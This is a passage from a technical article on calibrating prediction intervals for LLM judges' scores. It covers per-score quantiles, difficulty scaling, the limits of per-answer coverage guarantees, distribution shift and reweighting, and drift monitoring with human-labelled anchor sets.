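|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with q = 2 throughout | 62.5% | 82.8% | 100% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| Separate q | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage with separate q | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.1% | 95.8% |

With separate quantiles, the prediction interval runs from 1 to 3 for an answer scored 1 or 2 and covers the whole scale for any higher score. The average width rises from 2.7 to 3.7 points.

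A better nonconformity score could not avoid most of this extra width. LLaVA-Critic gave each of its five scores to more than 10% of the answers labelled 1, so a rule based only on the judge's score would miss more than 10% of those answers if it excluded the label 1 at any score. Even a 5 therefore needs an interval that reaches down to 1. The same is true of Gemini, which was much better at recognising bad answers but still gave a 5 to 11.3% of the answers labelled 1.

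Calibration also requires more labelled answers when a label is rare. About 11% of these answers have a label of 1, so a user would need to label roughly 900 at random to get 100 of them. If only 2% of answers were unsafe, getting 100 unsafe ones would require 5,000 labels. Searching among the answers the judge scored low would be quicker, but it would miss most of the bad answers that the judge scored too high. The q for label 1 would then be too small for those answers.

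### Intervals scaled by estimated difficulty

The interval's width can also vary continuously with the expected size of the judge's error. If d is an estimate of that size for a given answer, the user divides each calibration error by its d, finds q from these scaled errors, and reports the judge's score ± q × d. Average coverage is guaranteed even if d is a poor estimate, as long as the user fitted it on data outside the calibration set.

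The judge's log-probabilities contain some information about difficulty. Sheng and colleagues ran two standard statistical tests and found that the spread of the errors changed with the log-probabilities for every judge and criterion on both sets of summaries. The results for written reasoning were mixed. LVD, one of the methods they compared, uses this information by giving more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new one when it sets q.

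On the 14 visual tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that LVD's intervals were barely narrower than those of a method with a fixed half-width, averaging 3.21 points against 3.23 at nearly the same coverage. Conformalized quantile regression did worse, with intervals 3.95 points wide.

Scaling by the judge's confidence can even make matters worse when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the log-probabilities give d = 0.5 for the well-judged answers in the running example and d = 0.25 for the overscored ones, because fluent falsehoods look easy to grade. The scaled errors of the overscored answers then centre on 2/0.25 = 8. Reaching 90% coverage overall still requires covering half of these answers, so q = 8. The well-judged answers get a half-width of 4 instead of 2, while the overscored ones keep a half-width of 2 and 50% coverage.

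Making a judge less confident does not solve this by itself. When Kumar and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic write an analysis before scoring, it put more than 99% of its probability on one score for 25.6% of answers, down from 51.4%. Its exact agreement with people also fell slightly, from 33.9% to 32.2%. A better d would come from a model fitted to the judge's errors, using information from outside the judge's output, such as the task or whether a second judge disagrees.

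### Why no method can guarantee every answer

Ideally, a method would guarantee 90% coverage for each answer, but no useful method can do so without further assumptions. Vovk proved this in 2012, as did Lei and Wasserman in 2014. Barber and colleagues restate the result for labels that can be any number. If a method guarantees coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that does not recur.

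The exact text of a new answer almost never appears in the calibration data, so the data would look the same whichever label people would give that answer. On a five-point scale, if people would certainly give it a 1, the prediction set has to include 1 at least 90% of the time. The same holds for 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the set must contain at least 4.5 of the five labels on average.

Inputs that recur are an exception. There are only five whole-number scores, so a user can set a separate q for each one and get 90% coverage at every score. The interval for a 5 can still miss every bad answer that got a 5, if there are few enough of them.

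Barber and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of 90% coverage within every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of all answers. Intervals with 99% average coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most a tenth of it. They proved that no method can do essentially better. For LLaVA-Critic, 99% coverage would mean intervals close to the full scale, since at 98% coverage its rounded intervals already averaged 3.47 points wide with separate quantiles and 3.60 with a single quantile.

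The practical compromise is to name a limited number of groups in advance. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including methods that come close to individual coverage by assuming the nonconformity scores follow a mixture of distributions.

### A bias that changes after calibration

If a judge is biased during calibration, its errors raise q and the intervals widen. If the bias appears later, q stays the same and coverage falls instead. For normal errors and intervals calibrated to 90%, a new constant offset has these effects:

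| New offset | 0 | 0.25σ | 0.5σ | σ | 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 89% | 86% | 74% | 36% |

A half-point shift lowers coverage more when the intervals are narrow, to 74% if σ is 0.5 but only to 86% if σ is 1. A correction that removes a lot of error narrows the intervals, so it also makes their coverage more sensitive to later shifts.

In the R2CCP experiment mentioned earlier, Sheng and colleagues tested a large change in data by calibrating on SummEval and testing on DialSumm, and the reverse. Coverage was below 90% in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge, criterion and direction. The results for Qwen2.5-72B are typical. "Usual width" is the width of its intervals when calibration and test summaries came from the same set.

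| Criterion | SummEval to DialSumm: coverage | Width | Usual width | DialSumm to SummEval: coverage | Width | Usual width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 47% | 0.85 | 1.14 | 27% | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Consistency | 20% | 0.59 | 1.74 | 38% | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| Coherence | 72% | 2.07 | 1.41 | 48% | 1.49 | 2.44 |
| Relevance | 87% | 1.98 | 1.61 | 78% | 1.59 | 1.98 |

Overly narrow intervals explain only part of the low coverage. The consistency intervals carried over to SummEval were more than twice as wide as usual but covered only 38% of labels, so they must have been centered too far from the human labels. The fitted relation between the judge's output and the human labels no longer held. Different people rated the two datasets, so the change may be due as much to the raters as to the judge.

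### A changed mix of tasks

Sometimes the proportions of the groups change while the judge's errors within each group stay the same. If the overscored answers in the running example rose from 20% to 40% of the total, coverage with a half-width of 2.0 would fall to 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Separate quantiles for the two groups would not change.

A user with a single q can instead reweight the calibration items. Each overscored item would get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each other item a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which gives a half-width of about 2.34 and restores 90% coverage. This requires the new proportions but no new human labels.

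In *CS-WCP*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) tested eight judges on seven kinds of task, where the label was whether an answer was correct. They calibrated on one task and tested on another 336 times. Ordinary calibration averaged 88.2% coverage and fell below 90% in 128 cases. Their method estimates the group proportions from unlabelled samples and keeps a label if at least one plausible set of weights would keep it. This raised average coverage to 96.2% and reduced the number of cases below 90% to 48.

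The sets were larger, averaging 1.87 labels compared with 1.61 for ordinary calibration. Since there are only two possible labels, most sets contained both and so didn't indicate whether the answer was correct. Simply reweighting by the estimated proportions and aiming for 92.5% coverage instead of 90% did about as well, with 38 shortfalls and an average of 1.89 labels per set.

Reweighting also relies on the errors within each group staying the same, and only new human labels can show whether they have. Shihab and Afrin prove that if the relation between answers and labels can change freely, a method without new labels must include at least 1.8 of the two possible labels in its prediction sets, on average, to guarantee 90% coverage.

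### Monitoring and relabelling

When coverage drops, either the judge or the answers may have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a collection of human-labeled answers that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so if the gap between score and label changes, the judge must have changed.

The test has to allow for constant checking. Li found that the common practice of repeating a 5% significance test on the latest results after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of fair bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and grows as evidence of a change builds up. If there is no change, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Li's monitor uses a higher threshold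 because it runs several such bets at once. It detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs.

This test tracks the average gap on each criterion, so it can miss new systematic errors that cancel out, as when the judge becomes more lenient on long answers and harsher on short ones. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests also comparing the judge's old and new rankings of the anchors. This would detect many such changes, but not a constant shift in the judge's scores.

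Measuring accuracy does not replace these checks. *Continual Calibration* (2026) reports that coverage can collapse before accuracy does when developers keep fine-tuning a language model. The paper studies models' own predictions rather than grading, but its remedy also works for judges. The user can set aside some labelled items and recompute the threshold on them after every update. If the judge changes, the user can rescore the existing labelled answers and refit the correction and q without collecting new labels.

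If the answers have changed, the old labels no longer represent them, and people have to label some of the new answers. A random sample of 100 is enough to notice a large drop in coverage, since 90% coverage would give about 10 misses and 74% about 26. But if 2% of answers are unsafe, that sample will contain about two of them, which is too few to measure coverage on unsafe answers. The user therefore has to sample more heavily from the tasks or sources where dangerous errors are likely, and calculate coverage separately for each.
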